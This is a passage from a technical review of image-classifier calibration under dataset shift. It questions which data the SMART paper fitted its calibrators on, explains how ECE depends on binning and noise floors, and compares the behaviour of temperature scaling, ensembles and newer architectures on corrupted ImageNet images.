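SMART has the lowest ECE in every row, at most 1.26 points even where the raw ECE is above 20. Guo, Tao and colleagues did not fit SMART on clean photographs, so their conclusion that it is robust to shift does not follow from these results.

### Why the numbers suggest fitting on the shifted images

The results for temperature scaling are more revealing than those for SMART, because a single number can do only so much. With two classes, a temperature $T$ changes a confidence $p$ to $p'$ according to

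$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A temperature of 1.2 lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.86, which is about the size of correction the ResNet-50 needs on clean photographs. The model's raw ECE on sketches is 22 points, and lowering 0.90 by that much, to 0.68, requires a temperature of about 2.9. A temperature fitted on photographs would presumably be far too low for sketches.

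This calculation is only suggestive, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. If the remaining probability of 0.10 were spread evenly over the other 999 classes, a temperature of 1.2 would lower a confidence of 0.90 to 0.66. Networks probably spread their probabilities more widely on sketches than on photographs, so the same temperature can lower confidence more on sketches.

The difference between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, so the clean-fitted temperature changed the ResNet-50's mean confidence on photographs by at most 3.65 + 2.17, or 5.8 points. But if the network is overconfident at all levels on sketches, the same temperature would have had to lower its mean confidence there by at least 20 points to give an ECE of 2.06.

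A temperature fitted on clean images would also have to correct each test set by the right amount. Before temperature scaling, the ResNet-50's ECE ranges from 3.65 to 22.32 points across the test sets. After scaling, it is 2.17 on clean photographs, 1.97 on corrupted ones and 2.06 on sketches. For DenseNet-121, the scaled figures are 1.85, 1.58 and 1.67. Both networks are then slightly better calibrated on the shifted images than on the clean ones. This would be a remarkable coincidence if the temperature was fitted on clean images, but unsurprising if the researchers fitted a new one on each test set. The clean-fitted temperatures that Ovadia and colleagues tested showed no such consistency.

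The paper describes its fitting data in one sentence in an appendix. For "ImageNet-related datasets", 20% of "the official validation set" is used for fitting and the rest for testing. ImageNet-Sketch has no official validation set, and testing on the rest of ImageNet's photographs would not test the calibrator on sketches. The most natural reading is that Guo, Tao and colleagues split each dataset's own images, using 20% of the sketches for fitting and 80% for testing. But they could also have written the sentence about ordinary ImageNet and then applied it loosely to the other datasets.

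An earlier version of the paper, *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), contains two hints that SMART was fitted on shifted data for the shifted tests. One experiment varies the size of the fitting set on "both ImageNet (ResNet-50) and its corrupted variant", which suggests that the fitting images for ImageNet-C were corrupted. According to the limitations section, SMART could do worse where "no domain-specific calibration samples are available", which would be an odd caveat if the shifted results had been obtained without such samples.

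The earlier version also gives the size of the fitting set as 50 images, instead of the 20% in the 2026 version. But both versions report the same figures, to two decimals, for temperature scaling and spline calibration on ImageNet and its variants, so at most one of the two sizes can be right for these methods. Fifty images seems less likely, because both versions also include a method that fits a separate temperature for each of the 1,000 classes, and 50 images cover at most 50 classes.

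I therefore infer from the numbers and the wording that the calibrators were fitted on labelled target data, though I think the inference is strong only for temperature scaling and SMART.

 The paper links to released code, and the lines that load the fitting images would settle the matter.

### Whether all the methods shared one fitting set

The spline results don't fit this reading. On clean photographs, spline calibration reduces the ResNet-50's ECE to 0.62 points, compared with 2.17 for temperature scaling. On sketches, its ECE is 9.76, nearly five times as high as with temperature scaling. The standard deviation over five runs was only 0.22, so one bad run cannot explain the gap.

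The spline removed only a little over half of the raw error on sketches, which suggests that it was fitted on photographs. If it had been fitted on 10,000 labelled sketches, it should have done about as well on sketches as on photographs. Even the constant confidence of 0.24 would have an ECE of about 0.4 points. ProCal, which takes into account how close an image lies to others, shows the same pattern, with an ECE for the ResNet-50 of 1.08 points on photographs and 9.52 on sketches.

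Hekler and colleagues fitted every calibrator, including a spline, on the same clean photographs. The gap between the spline and temperature scaling narrowed as the corruption grew stronger, and for a ViT-B/16 at severity 5 temperature scaling did better. Two results in the SMART paper differ from this pattern. For ViT-B/16 at severity 5, the ECE is 5.24 points with temperature scaling and 1.71 with the spline. For the ResNet-50, the gap is larger on sketches than on photographs and in the opposite direction.

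The simplest explanation is that temperature scaling and SMART were fitted on shifted images and the spline, at least for some networks, on clean ones. Guo, Tao and colleagues say the spline does poorly because it overfits the validation data and fails when the images change, which makes sense only if its validation data differed from its test data.

Other figures complicate this account. Feature clipping, which caps large values inside the network, leaves Swin-B's ECE on photographs unchanged at 5.05 points but lowers it from 24.61 to 1.70 on sketches, which suggests that the method was fitted on sketches. But it raises DenseNet-121's ECE on sketches from 20.13 to 22.67, which seems unlikely if it was fitted on them. Temperature scaling made ViT-B/16 worse on at least eight individual corruptions, including snow and shot noise, even though its average ECE on ImageNet-C fell. This could happen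 with a temperature fitted either on all the corruptions together or on clean images.

Some of the odd figures may be mistakes. The paper gives DenseNet-121 an accuracy of 31.55% on sketches after spline calibration, but about 24% with the other methods. Swin-B, in the next row, also has 31.55%, so someone probably copied its figure into the wrong place. Any single cell is therefore weak evidence, but the pattern for temperature scaling holds across both convolutional networks and both shifted datasets.

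If the fitting sets differed, the comparison between SMART and the spline on sketches is unfair, and the spline may look weak under shift because of its fitting data. The comparison between SMART and temperature scaling would still be fair if both were fitted on sketches, but most of the improvement would then come from the labelled sketches rather than from SMART. For the ResNet-50, SMART lowers the ECE by 21.4 points and temperature scaling alone lowers it by 20.3, or 95% as much. For Swin-B the share is 78%, so SMART's greater flexibility matters more there.

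### Stating the protocol

A short description of the fitting data can be clear. Minderer and colleagues also reserved 20% of the ImageNet validation set for fitting, but they state that these photographs were clean and randomly chosen, and that they excluded the corrupted copies when testing on ImageNet-C. Readers therefore know that the temperature was fitted on clean images and that no photograph was used for both fitting and testing. Hekler and colleagues give the same information about their 10% split.

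Results for calibrators fitted on clean data can look much worse than those in the SMART paper when they are reported this way. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, one of the newer models they tested, by 3.4 points at severity 5. The two studies probably tested different things, so this result does not show that temperature scaling is a worse method than the SMART paper suggests.

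A report on calibration under shift should state:

- which dataset the fitting images came from, how many there were, and whether the calibrator used their labels;
- whether the test set contains the same photographs or other versions of them;
- whether there was one calibrator for the whole test set or a separate one for each corruption and severity;
- whether every method in a table used the same fitting images, and if not, which used what;
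- which images the researchers used to choose any other settings.

The last item is easy to overlook, but choosing settings is also a form of fitting. SMART's objective has two settings: the width over which it spreads each image across the bins, and the smoothing constant $\delta$. Guo, Tao and colleagues tried 20 combinations with the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and the ECE ranged from 0.61 to 3.11 points. A researcher who picked the best combination by its ECE on sketches would have fitted the calibrator partly on labelled sketches, even if every temperature came from clean photographs.

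SMART reports an ECE of 0.92 points on ImageNet-Sketch but does not specify which data the methods were fitted on. If each method was fitted on 10,000 labelled sketches and tested on the other 40,000, the result would be useful to people who can label their own images. The same ECE would be far more surprising if each method was fitted on 10,000 clean photographs and tested on all 50,000 sketches.

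## Computing the calibration error and its margin of error

On clean ImageNet photographs, Guo, Tao and colleagues report that DenseNet-121 has an ECE of 0.57 points with SMART and 0.81 with spline calibration. A gap this small can come from chance or from how they computed the ECE, even if both methods were fitted on the same images. Computing an ECE requires choosing the bins, whether to look at the top class or at every class, and how to combine corruptions.

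### Equal-width or equal-mass bins

Equal-width bins split the range of confidences into equal intervals, while equal-mass bins each hold the same number of images. Fifteen equal-width bins are the most common choice. Networks give many clean photographs a confidence near 1, so the top equal-width bin holds a large share of the images and the other bins hold few.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, compared equal-width and equal-mass bins by simulation. They fitted two curves to the outputs of each of ten trained networks, one for how often each confidence occurs and one for the accuracy at each confidence. From each pair of curves they could calculate a true calibration error. They then drew simulated test sets from the curves and measured how far the estimates fell from the true value. Equal-mass bins gave less bias for every binned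 estimator they tried, though the advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where confidences cluster less than on easier datasets.

The choice between equal-width and equal-mass bins hardly affects large errors. The ResNet-50's raw ECE on ImageNet-Sketch is 22.32 points with equal-width bins and 22.31 with equal-mass bins. When errors are small, the choice can change how methods rank. For a Wide-ResNet on clean photographs, SMART has a lower ECE than the spline with equal-width bins (0.52 points against 0.66) but a higher one with equal-mass bins (0.87 against 0.83).

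### Too few bins and too many

Wide bins can hide calibration errors because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin runs from 0.5 to 1. Half of its images have a confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.70, and the other half have a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80. Confidence is off by 10 points in each half, but the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the bin contributes 0 to the ECE.

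Narrow bins have the opposite problem. They hold fewer images, so the accuracy in each differs more from its true value by chance, and because the ECE takes absolute values, chance errors in both directions add to it. Minderer and colleagues derive the size of this effect for a version of the ECE that squares the gaps. For a bin with $n_b$ images, true accuracy $\alpha$ and true mean confidence $\gamma$,

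$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\text{acc} - \text{conf})^2\bigr] = (\alpha - \gamma)^2 + \frac{1}{n_b}\,\text{Var}(C - A),$$

where $C$ is an image's confidence and $A$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last term is pure chance. It shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%, because predictions that are nearly always right vary little. Extra bins therefore raise the ECE more for weak networks than for strong ones.

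The number of bins can reverse a conclusion about which networks are better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues tested many versions of BiT, a family of ResNets, that differed in size and in how much data they had trained on before ImageNet. After temperature scaling, the ECE changed almost linearly with the error rate, but the more accurate networks looked worse calibrated with few bins and better calibrated with many. Considering accuracy and ECE together helps, because the set of networks that no other network beat on both rarely changed with the binning.

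The best number of bins, $M$, grows with the number of test images, $n$, as Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derive upper bounds on the bias for both kinds of bins and use them to find an optimal number in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*. Roughly, if the error from wide bins shrinks as $1/M$ and the error from chance grows as $\sqrt{M/n}$, their sum is smallest when $M$ is proportional to $n^{1/3}$, so eight times as many images would justify only twice as many bins.

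The number of bins can also be chosen from the data. Kängsepp and colleagues do this by cross-validation. They fit the binned calibration map on part of the test set and keep the number of bins whose map best predicts which answers are right in the rest. Roelofs and colleagues propose a sweep, which increases the number of equal-mass bins for as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. When they used the sweep to choose among three calibrators, they got the best one for seven of ten networks, compared with three of ten using the usual 15 equal-width bins. Neither method identified the best calibrator for either of the two ImageNet networks.

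The sweep is risky under shift because it assumes that accuracy always rises with confidence. Roelofs and colleagues defend this assumption only when shifts within the data are negligible. If accuracy on sketches really dips at some confidence level, the sweep will stop early and the wide bins will hide error. Roelofs and colleagues also recommend a debiased estimator, which subtracts an estimate of the chance error from each bin. It doesn't need that assumption, and it did better than the sweep on perfectly calibrated networks.

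### The noise floor

Even a perfectly calibrated network has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) calls this the noise floor and proves that adding test images does not remove it if the bins narrow so fast that the number of images in each stays bounded.

The floor is easy to calculate. In a bin of $n_b$ images with confidence near $p$, the accuracy of a perfectly calibrated network differs from $p$ by a chance error with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_b}$. The average size of such an error, ignoring its sign, is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ or about 0.80 standard deviations. With $n$ images in $M$ equal-mass bins, each bin holds $n/M$ images, so

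$$\text{floor} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \, \sqrt{\frac{M}{n}} \; \times \; \text{average of } \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

If the confidences lie evenly between 0 and 1, the last average is $\pi/8$, or 0.393. For 40,000 images in 15 bins the floor is 0.80 × 0.0194 × 0.393 = 0.0061, or about 0.6 points. The same formula gives these floors, in points:

| Test images | 15 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
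| 10,000 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 40,000 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The floor is lower when confidences cluster near 1, because $p(1-p)$ is small there. If half of the 40,000 images have a confidence of about 0.98 and the rest are spread evenly over the other 14 equal-width bins, the floor is about 0.5 points. If every confidence is close to 0.95, the floor is about 0.3 points.

With evenly spread confidences and a test set of 40,000 images, a perfectly calibrated network has an average ECE of about 0.6 points. The standard deviation between test sets is about 0.12 points, so most values fall between 0.4 and 0.85, and ECEs of 0.5 and 0.8 can both come from perfect calibration. Real differences also look smaller when the ECE is close to 0.6. A network with a true gap of 0.5 points in every bin would have an average ECE of only about 0.7. The distortion disappears at much higher ECEs, and a true gap of 3 points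 gives an ECE of about 3.

On clean ImageNet, SMART's ECE ranges from 0.46 to 0.71 points across six networks. A perfectly calibrated network would score about the same, so this is a good result, but it leaves little room to rank SMART against other good methods. On DenseNet-121, the spline's ECE is 0.81, which is 0.24 higher than SMART's. The spline's standard deviation over five runs is 0.35, so the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. Even 1.5 may be too high, because the runs may not be independent. If each run drew a new test set of 40,000 from the same 50,000 photographs, any two runs would share about 32,000 of them.

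The floor also matters with the 100 bins that Minderer and colleagues use. They report an ECE of 1.0 points for a vision transformer with 80.6% accuracy on clean photographs. If two-thirds of its confidences are near 0.98 and the rest are spread evenly below that, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of about 0.9 points.

Anyone with the test confidences can find the floor by simulation instead. Each run marks every prediction as right with a probability equal to its confidence, then computes the ECE with the usual bins. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of ECEs that perfect calibration would produce with these confidences.

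A calibration test on a small set of images can miss large errors. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a test for miscalibration that wrongly rejects a perfectly calibrated network 5% of the time. The test needed more than 10,000 images to detect an error of 2 points, and with fewer than 500 images it reliably detected only errors above 10 points. They used the squared version of the error, so the thresholds for the ordinary ECE will differ somewhat.

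### Top-class or class-wise error

The top-class ECE ignores the probabilities of the other 999 classes. The class-wise ECE bins the images separately for each class $j$, by the probability that the network gives to that class, and averages over the $K$ classes:

$$\text{class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{|B_{b,j}|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{freq}(B_{b,j}) - \text{prob}(B_{b,j}) \bigr|$$

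Here $\text{freq}$ is the share of images in the bin that belong to class $j$, and $\text{prob}$ is their mean probability for it.

The two measures are on different scales. Within one class, the inner sum cannot exceed the class's frequency plus its mean probability. Each of these adds up to 1 over all classes, and the class-wise ECE averages over the $K$ classes, so it cannot exceed $2/K$. With 1,000 classes the maximum is 0.2 percentage points, so a class-wise ECE of 0.1 points would be very poor.

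This limit probably explains a pattern that Guo, Tao and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. A ResNet-50's top-class ECE rose from 4.34 points on CIFAR-10 to 17.53 on CIFAR-100, but its class-wise ECE fell from 0.91 to 0.38. The formula takes absolute values before averaging, so errors in different classes cannot cancel, although Guo, Tao and colleagues suggest that they average out when there are more classes.

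The class-wise ECE is also noisier relative to its size. A test set of 40,000 ImageNet photographs has about 40 of each class, too few to estimate frequencies well in 15 bins.

### Pooling corruptions or averaging over them

Suppose a network gives every image a confidence of 0.60, and it classifies 75% of blurred images and 45% of noisy images correctly. Pooling equal numbers of both gives an accuracy of 60% and an ECE of 0. Computing the ECE separately gives 15 percentage points for each corruption, so the mean is also 15.

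The pooled ECE is suitable when blurred and noisy images are equally common and the user cannot tell them apart. But if a camera always produced noisy images, the classifier's predictions would be 15 points overconfident. Because image corruption in practice often comes from one source at a time, the mean of the separate ECEs is usually the better summary. Multi-domain temperature scaling aims to correct calibration for each corruption while taking the others into account.

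With equal numbers of images and the same bin edges, the pooled ECE can never exceed the mean of the separate ECEs, because pooling lets opposite gaps cancel but cannot create new ones. But averaging does not lower the noise floor. Fifteen ECEs with a floor of 0.6 points each have an average floor of 0.6 points. Pooling their 600,000 images would lower the floor to about 0.16 points if each image came from a different photograph. The images are versions of only 40,000 photographs, so the true floor lies between 0.16 and 0.6 points.

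Guo, Tao and colleagues write only that they averaged all corruption types at severity 5, so SMART's 0.62 points for the ResNet-50 could be either a mean of separate ECEs or one ECE computed on pooled predictions. A mean that low would be remarkable, because the network would be close to perfect calibration on nearly every corruption. The pooled ECE could be that low even if the errors on individual corruptions were much larger, because they can cancel.

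### The proximity-informed error

Errors can also cancel within a single test set. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, compared images that had similar confidences but differed in proximity, a measure of how closely an image resembles others. They compute it from the average distance to the image's ten nearest neighbours in the network's last layer of features:

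$$D(X) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \text{dist}(X, X_i)\Bigr)$$

At the same confidence, networks tended to misclassify images with few close neighbours more often than other images. The difference was statistically significant for over 80% of 504 ImageNet networks.

To capture such errors, Xiong and colleagues define the proximity-informed expected calibration error (PIECE), which compares confidence with accuracy among images that share both their confidence and their proximity:

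$$\text{PIECE} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P},D}\Bigl[\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P}, D) - \hat{P}\,\bigr|\,\Bigr]$$

In their example, every image has a confidence of 0.70, but accuracy is 0.50 in a low-proximity half and 0.90 in a high-proximity half. The ECE is 0 and the PIECE is 20 points. They prove that the true PIECE is never smaller than the true ECE, and that the two are equal when no errors cancel across proximities.

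The same method works with any other property in place of $D$. In the example of blur and noise, using the corruption type would give an error of 15 points. Using proximity would reveal that error only if blurred and noisy images differed in how close their neighbours are.

PIECE has a high noise floor because Xiong and colleagues divide each of 15 confidence bins into 10 proximity bins. With 150 bins, 40,000 images and evenly spread confidences, the floor is about 1.9 points. On 50,000 images from iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, their lowest PIECE for any method was 1.38 points, while the floor for evenly spread confidences would be 1.7. A PIECE above the ECE therefore doesn't prove that errors cancel. To check, one can shuffle the proximities among the images in each confidence bin and recompute PIECE. Only the excess over the shuffled value is evidence of cancellation.

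### Measures without bins

A small change in confidence can greatly change the ECE if it moves predictions across a bin edge. Suppose every confidence is 0.50 and half the predictions are right, so the ECE is 0. Now raise the confidence to 0.51 for the right predictions and lower it to 0.49 for the wrong ones. With 10 equal-width bins, the edge at 0.50 separates the two groups and the ECE rises to 49 points. With 15 equal-width bins, both groups fall into the same bin and the ECE stays at 0.

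The smooth calibration error avoids these jumps. Guo, Tao and colleagues give its definition as

$$\text{smCE} = \sup_{\varphi} \, \bigl| \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(A - C)\,\varphi(C)\bigr] \, \bigr|,$$

where $\varphi$ can be any function of confidence that takes values between −1 and 1 and has a slope no steeper than 1. If $\varphi$ could switch freely between −1 and 1, it could match the sign of the gap at every confidence, and the formula would give the true ECE. The limit on its slope means that nearby confidences get nearly the same weight. In the example, $\varphi$ can change by at most 0.02 between 0.49 and 0.51, so the smooth error is only 0.5 points.

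SmoothECE is a different measure with a similar name. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), it averages the difference between outcome and confidence over neighbouring confidences, using a bell-shaped weight. A short search can find the bell width that equals the resulting error, so the user has nothing to tune. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) instead adds random noise to the logits, which removes the jumps but requires the user to choose the amount of noise.

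Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prefer a cumulative measure. They sort the images by confidence, add up the differences between outcome and confidence starting from the lowest confidence, divide by the number of images, and take the range of the running total. For the 1,000 images in three bins from the first worked example of an ECE, the total rises to 0.5 points over the underconfident images and then falls to −3.7, so the range is 4.2 points, compared with an ECE of 4.7. With 40,000 images and evenly spread confidences, a perfectly calibrated classifier gets about 0.3 points, and this value keeps falling as the test set grows. However, the measure reflects only the worst continuous stretch of confidences, so it can be much smaller than the ECE when overconfidence and underconfidence alternate.

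*V-ECE* (2026) reduces the problem to finding the direction of the error. Its estimator uses a recalibration function that should be fitted on separate images. For the absolute error, the estimate is unbiased if this function correctly distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence wherever confidence and accuracy differ, even if it gets the size of the difference wrong. A perfectly calibrated network has no such differences, so its estimated error averages zero.

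### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

None of these measures penalises confidence that carries no information, such as that of the crude calibrator that gives every image the same value. The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) do. Applied to whether each prediction is right, they are

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (C_i - A_i)^2, \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[A_i \log C_i + (1 - A_i)\log(1 - C_i)\bigr].$$

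Both also have versions that use the probabilities of all classes, such as the NLL used to fit a temperature. They are proper scores, meaning that the true probabilities score best on average.

Take three sets of confidences for a network with 75% accuracy. In the second and third, half the images have each confidence.

| Confidence | Accuracy at that confidence | ECE (points) | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
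| 0.75 for every image | 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 or 0.55 | 0.95 or 0.55 | 0 | 0.148 | 0.443 |
| 0.99 or 0.59 | 0.95 or 0.55 | 4 | 0.149 | 0.466 |

The third set is 4 points overconfident but still much more useful than the first, because it separates safe predictions from doubtful ones. This ability is called sharpness, and *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends plotting it beside calibration. SmoothECE plots without sharpness made it hard to choose between two common calibrators, histogram binning and isotonic regression.

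Neither score can replace the ECE, because both also depend on accuracy. Minderer and colleagues found that the two scores and the error rate were all highly correlated across the networks they tested, so they also compared how far each network's score was from the value predicted from its error rate. Calibrators that don't change the predicted class are easier to compare, since they all have the same accuracy. For calibrators that adjust confidence with a single curve, Kängsepp and colleagues prove that a difference in expected Brier score equals the difference in mean squared distance from the true calibration map, so the Brier score is a good way to compare two such calibrators without choosing bins.

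The scores can still improve while the ECE gets worse. When Guo, Tao and colleagues trained SMART's small network with the NLL on a ViT-B/32, the NLL fell by 15% between the 30th and 80th passes through the data while the ECE rose by 8%. They treat this as a fault of the NLL, but the confidences may have become both sharper and slightly less calibrated, which many users would accept.

### Bootstrap intervals

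A bootstrap estimates the margin of error from a single test set. It draws images from the test set with replacement until the sample is as large as the test set, computes the ECE on that sample, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the ECE values form an interval.

The bootstrap interval works well for large calibration errors but badly near the noise floor, because resampling adds more chance error to what the test set already has. For a perfectly calibrated network whose ECE averages 0.6 points, the bootstrap values average about 0.86, so the interval lies too high. Roelofs and colleagues make the related point that resampling can measure an estimator's variance but not its bias.

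Bootstrapping the difference between two calibrators' ECEs, using the same resampled images for both, is a better way to compare them than computing a separate interval for each. Much of the sampling error is common to both ECEs and cancels in the difference, so this method can detect smaller differences. An interval for the difference in Brier scores is a useful check because the Brier score does not depend on bins.

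On ImageNet-C, the bootstrap should resample the original photographs and keep all the corrupted versions of each one together. Drawing each corrupted image separately would make the confidence interval too narrow. Even a correct interval accounts only for the choice of test images, not for the variation between training runs that Jordan measured.

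## Corrupted images: how confidence behaves across architectures

Three studies, from 2019, 2021 and 2025, measured how calibration changes as ImageNet-C images become more heavily corrupted. Their results differ, mainly because the networks had changed between studies. Every calibrator in their results, including every temperature, was fitted only on clean images.

| Study | Networks | Corruption types | Raw ECE as severity rises |
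|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 | 16 | Rises |
| Minderer and colleagues, 2021 | 180 networks from several families | 15 | Rises, but more slowly for the newer families |
| Hekler and colleagues, 2025 | Six networks, three older and three newer | 19 | Rises for the older networks, falls for the newer ones |

### A convolutional network in 2019

Ovadia and colleagues trained their ResNet on images varied only by random cropping and mirroring. They then computed a separate ECE for each of 80 test sets, one for every combination of corruption type and severity. Their appendix summarises the 80 values by quartiles: a quarter of the values lie below the lower quartile, half below the median and three quarters below the upper quartile. In points, the ECE was:

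| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 3.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Dropout throughout the network | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling lowers each quartile of calibration error by about 3 points, which is 46% of the raw error at the lower quartile but 21% at the upper one. These shares are approximate, because two methods can have their quartiles on different test sets, but they suggest how temperature scaling loses its benefit. It still lowers confidence on badly corrupted images, but by roughly the amount that clean images needed, and badly corrupted images need a much larger correction.

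Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units. Averaging the probabilities from 128 such runs per image cut the median ECE to 4.3 points. However, the median Brier score was 0.754, worse than the 0.733 of raw confidence and the 0.726 of temperature scaling, and the negative log-likelihood was also the worst of the three methods. Ovadia and colleagues conclude from their image experiments that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling, but their ImageNet tables support this only for the ECE. Dropout's probabilities matched its accuracy better, but either the accuracy was lower or the probabilities separated right predictions from wrong ones less well.

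The ensemble had the best median on all three measures, including a Brier score of 0.667, and its ECE grew far less between the lower and upper quartiles than any other method's.

### Why ensembles hold up better

An ensemble is a group of networks that share an architecture and training set but start from different random weights. For each image, it averages the networks' probabilities and predicts the class with the highest average.

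Suppose five networks all give the same class a probability of 0.84 on a clean photograph, with 0.11 for the runner-up. The ensemble's confidence is also 0.84. Now suppose noise leads two of the five to swap the top two classes, while each network remains as confident as before. The ensemble gives the majority's class a probability of

$$\frac{3 \times 0.84 + 2 \times 0.11}{5} \approx 0.55.$$

The ensemble's confidence has dropped by 29 points, although no single network's confidence changed. Temperature scaling cannot lower confidence this way because it uses only one network's logits. The ensemble still fails if the corruption causes all five networks to make the same error.

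An ensemble averages its members' probabilities for each class, so its confidence (the highest of these averages) cannot exceed the members' average confidence. Averaging also tends to raise accuracy, and ensembles were the most accurate method under shift in the 2019 study. Lower confidence and higher accuracy both reduce overconfidence of the kind the ResNet showed.

The extra parameters in an ensemble do not seem to explain its better calibration. On CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single ResNet, and the larger network was no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computation and storage of one, but five networks gave most of the improvement.

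*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also found ensembles among the most effective ways to keep calibration under shift. The best results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. Calibrating each member before averaging worked better under shift than calibrating the finished ensemble. One possible reason is that averaging well-calibrated members leaves the ensemble slightly underconfident on clean images, which offsets some of the overconfidence under shift. Fitting a temperature to the whole ensemble would remove that underconfidence.

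The same arithmetic makes ensembles risky when the members are already underconfident, because averaging can only lower their confidence further. Some kinds of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), such as mixup, make networks less confident. This may be why the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that naively combining ensembles with data augmentation can harm calibration.

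### Networks without convolutions in 2021

The 2019 results describe a single architecture. Two years later, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 networks on the 15 main corruption types at all five severities. Two of the newer families, the vision transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, use no convolutions and instead cut the image into square patches. A vision transformer then uses attention to calculate how much each patch should draw on every other patch, while MLP-Mixer combines the patches with ordinary fully connected layers.

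Calibration still got worse as corruption became more severe, but more slowly in these two families. Initial underconfidence cannot explain much of this difference, at least for the best-calibrated networks. The vision transformer with an ECE of 1.0 points on clean photographs had little underconfidence to offset later overconfidence. If its ECE stayed low under corruption, its confidence must have fallen almost as fast as its accuracy.

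Larger models were also more robust under shift than smaller ones in the same family. This goes against the 2017 explanation by Guo and colleagues, which linked overconfidence to large networks. Doubling the filters did not help in the 2019 experiment, but that experiment widened one small network on CIFAR-10, whereas the 2021 comparison covers a much greater range of sizes and includes many networks trained on far more data. Extra capacity may help only when there is enough training data.

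Minderer and colleagues also compared networks with different amounts of pretraining, the training on very large image collections that many newer networks receive before ImageNet. They found that neither pretraining nor size fully explains the differences in calibration between families, and they take this as a sign that architecture is a major determinant of calibration.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison leaves out a third possible explanation, which is that families also differ in their training recipes, including augmentation, the form of the labels and the length of training. Designers of a new architecture usually choose a recipe to go with it, so comparing published networks cannot easily separate the effects of the two.

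EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, one of the networks in the study, was early evidence that the training recipe matters. This convolutional network, trained partly on labels produced by another network, was underconfident on clean images, and its calibration improved under shift. Minderer and colleagues treated it as an exception and did not consider it better calibrated in general. Four years later, three of the six networks in the next large study behaved the same way.

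### Underconfident networks in 2025

Hekler and colleagues took six trained networks from a public library, fitted calibrators on 10% of the clean ImageNet validation images, and tested them on clean and corrupted versions of the other 90%.

| Network | Design | Training before ImageNet | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | None | Older |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | Larger version of ImageNet | Older |
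| Swin-S3-B | Transformer | None | Older |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | Larger version of ImageNet | Newer |
| BEiT-B/16 | Transformer | Larger version of ImageNet, partly by filling in hidden patches | Newer |
| EVA-S/14 | Transformer | Larger version of ImageNet, by filling in hidden patches | Newer |

On clean photographs, the more accurate networks had larger expected calibration errors (ECE), whether computed with 15, 25 or 50 bins. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 9.4 points, while the ViT classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 3.8 points. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was about 77%.

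As corruption grew stronger, the older networks' raw ECE rose while the newer networks' fell, even though the newer ones also lost accuracy. Temperature scaling corrected the newer networks' underconfidence well on clean images, but it helped less as severity increased and eventually made calibration worse. For EVA, it raised the ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5. None of the calibrators had much effect on Swin, on clean or shifted images, and Hekler and colleagues do not know why.

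The table makes it hard to attribute the difference to any single design feature. The newer group contains two transformers and a convolutional network, ConvNeXt, so the presence or absence of convolutions doesn't explain it. Training on the larger version of ImageNet doesn't explain it alone, because the ViT also did so but behaved like the older networks. Learning to fill in hidden patches can't account for the whole group either, because ConvNeXt wasn't trained that way.

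### How two errors offset each other

Hekler and colleagues attribute the falling ECE to the newer networks being underconfident on clean images, which partly offsets the rise in confidence relative to accuracy when images are corrupted. A short calculation shows when this makes temperature scaling harmful.

Let $u$ be a network's underconfidence on clean images, in points, and let $d$ be the number of points by which a corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy. Suppose that all the network's predictions err in the same direction, and that a temperature fitted on clean images raises mean confidence by $u$ at every severity. The ECE on corrupted images is then

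$$\text{raw ECE} = |d - u|, \qquad \text{ECE after temperature scaling} = d.$$

Temperature scaling helps when $d$ is less than half of $u$ and does harm beyond that. The harm grows until $d$ reaches $u$, then stays at $u$ points.

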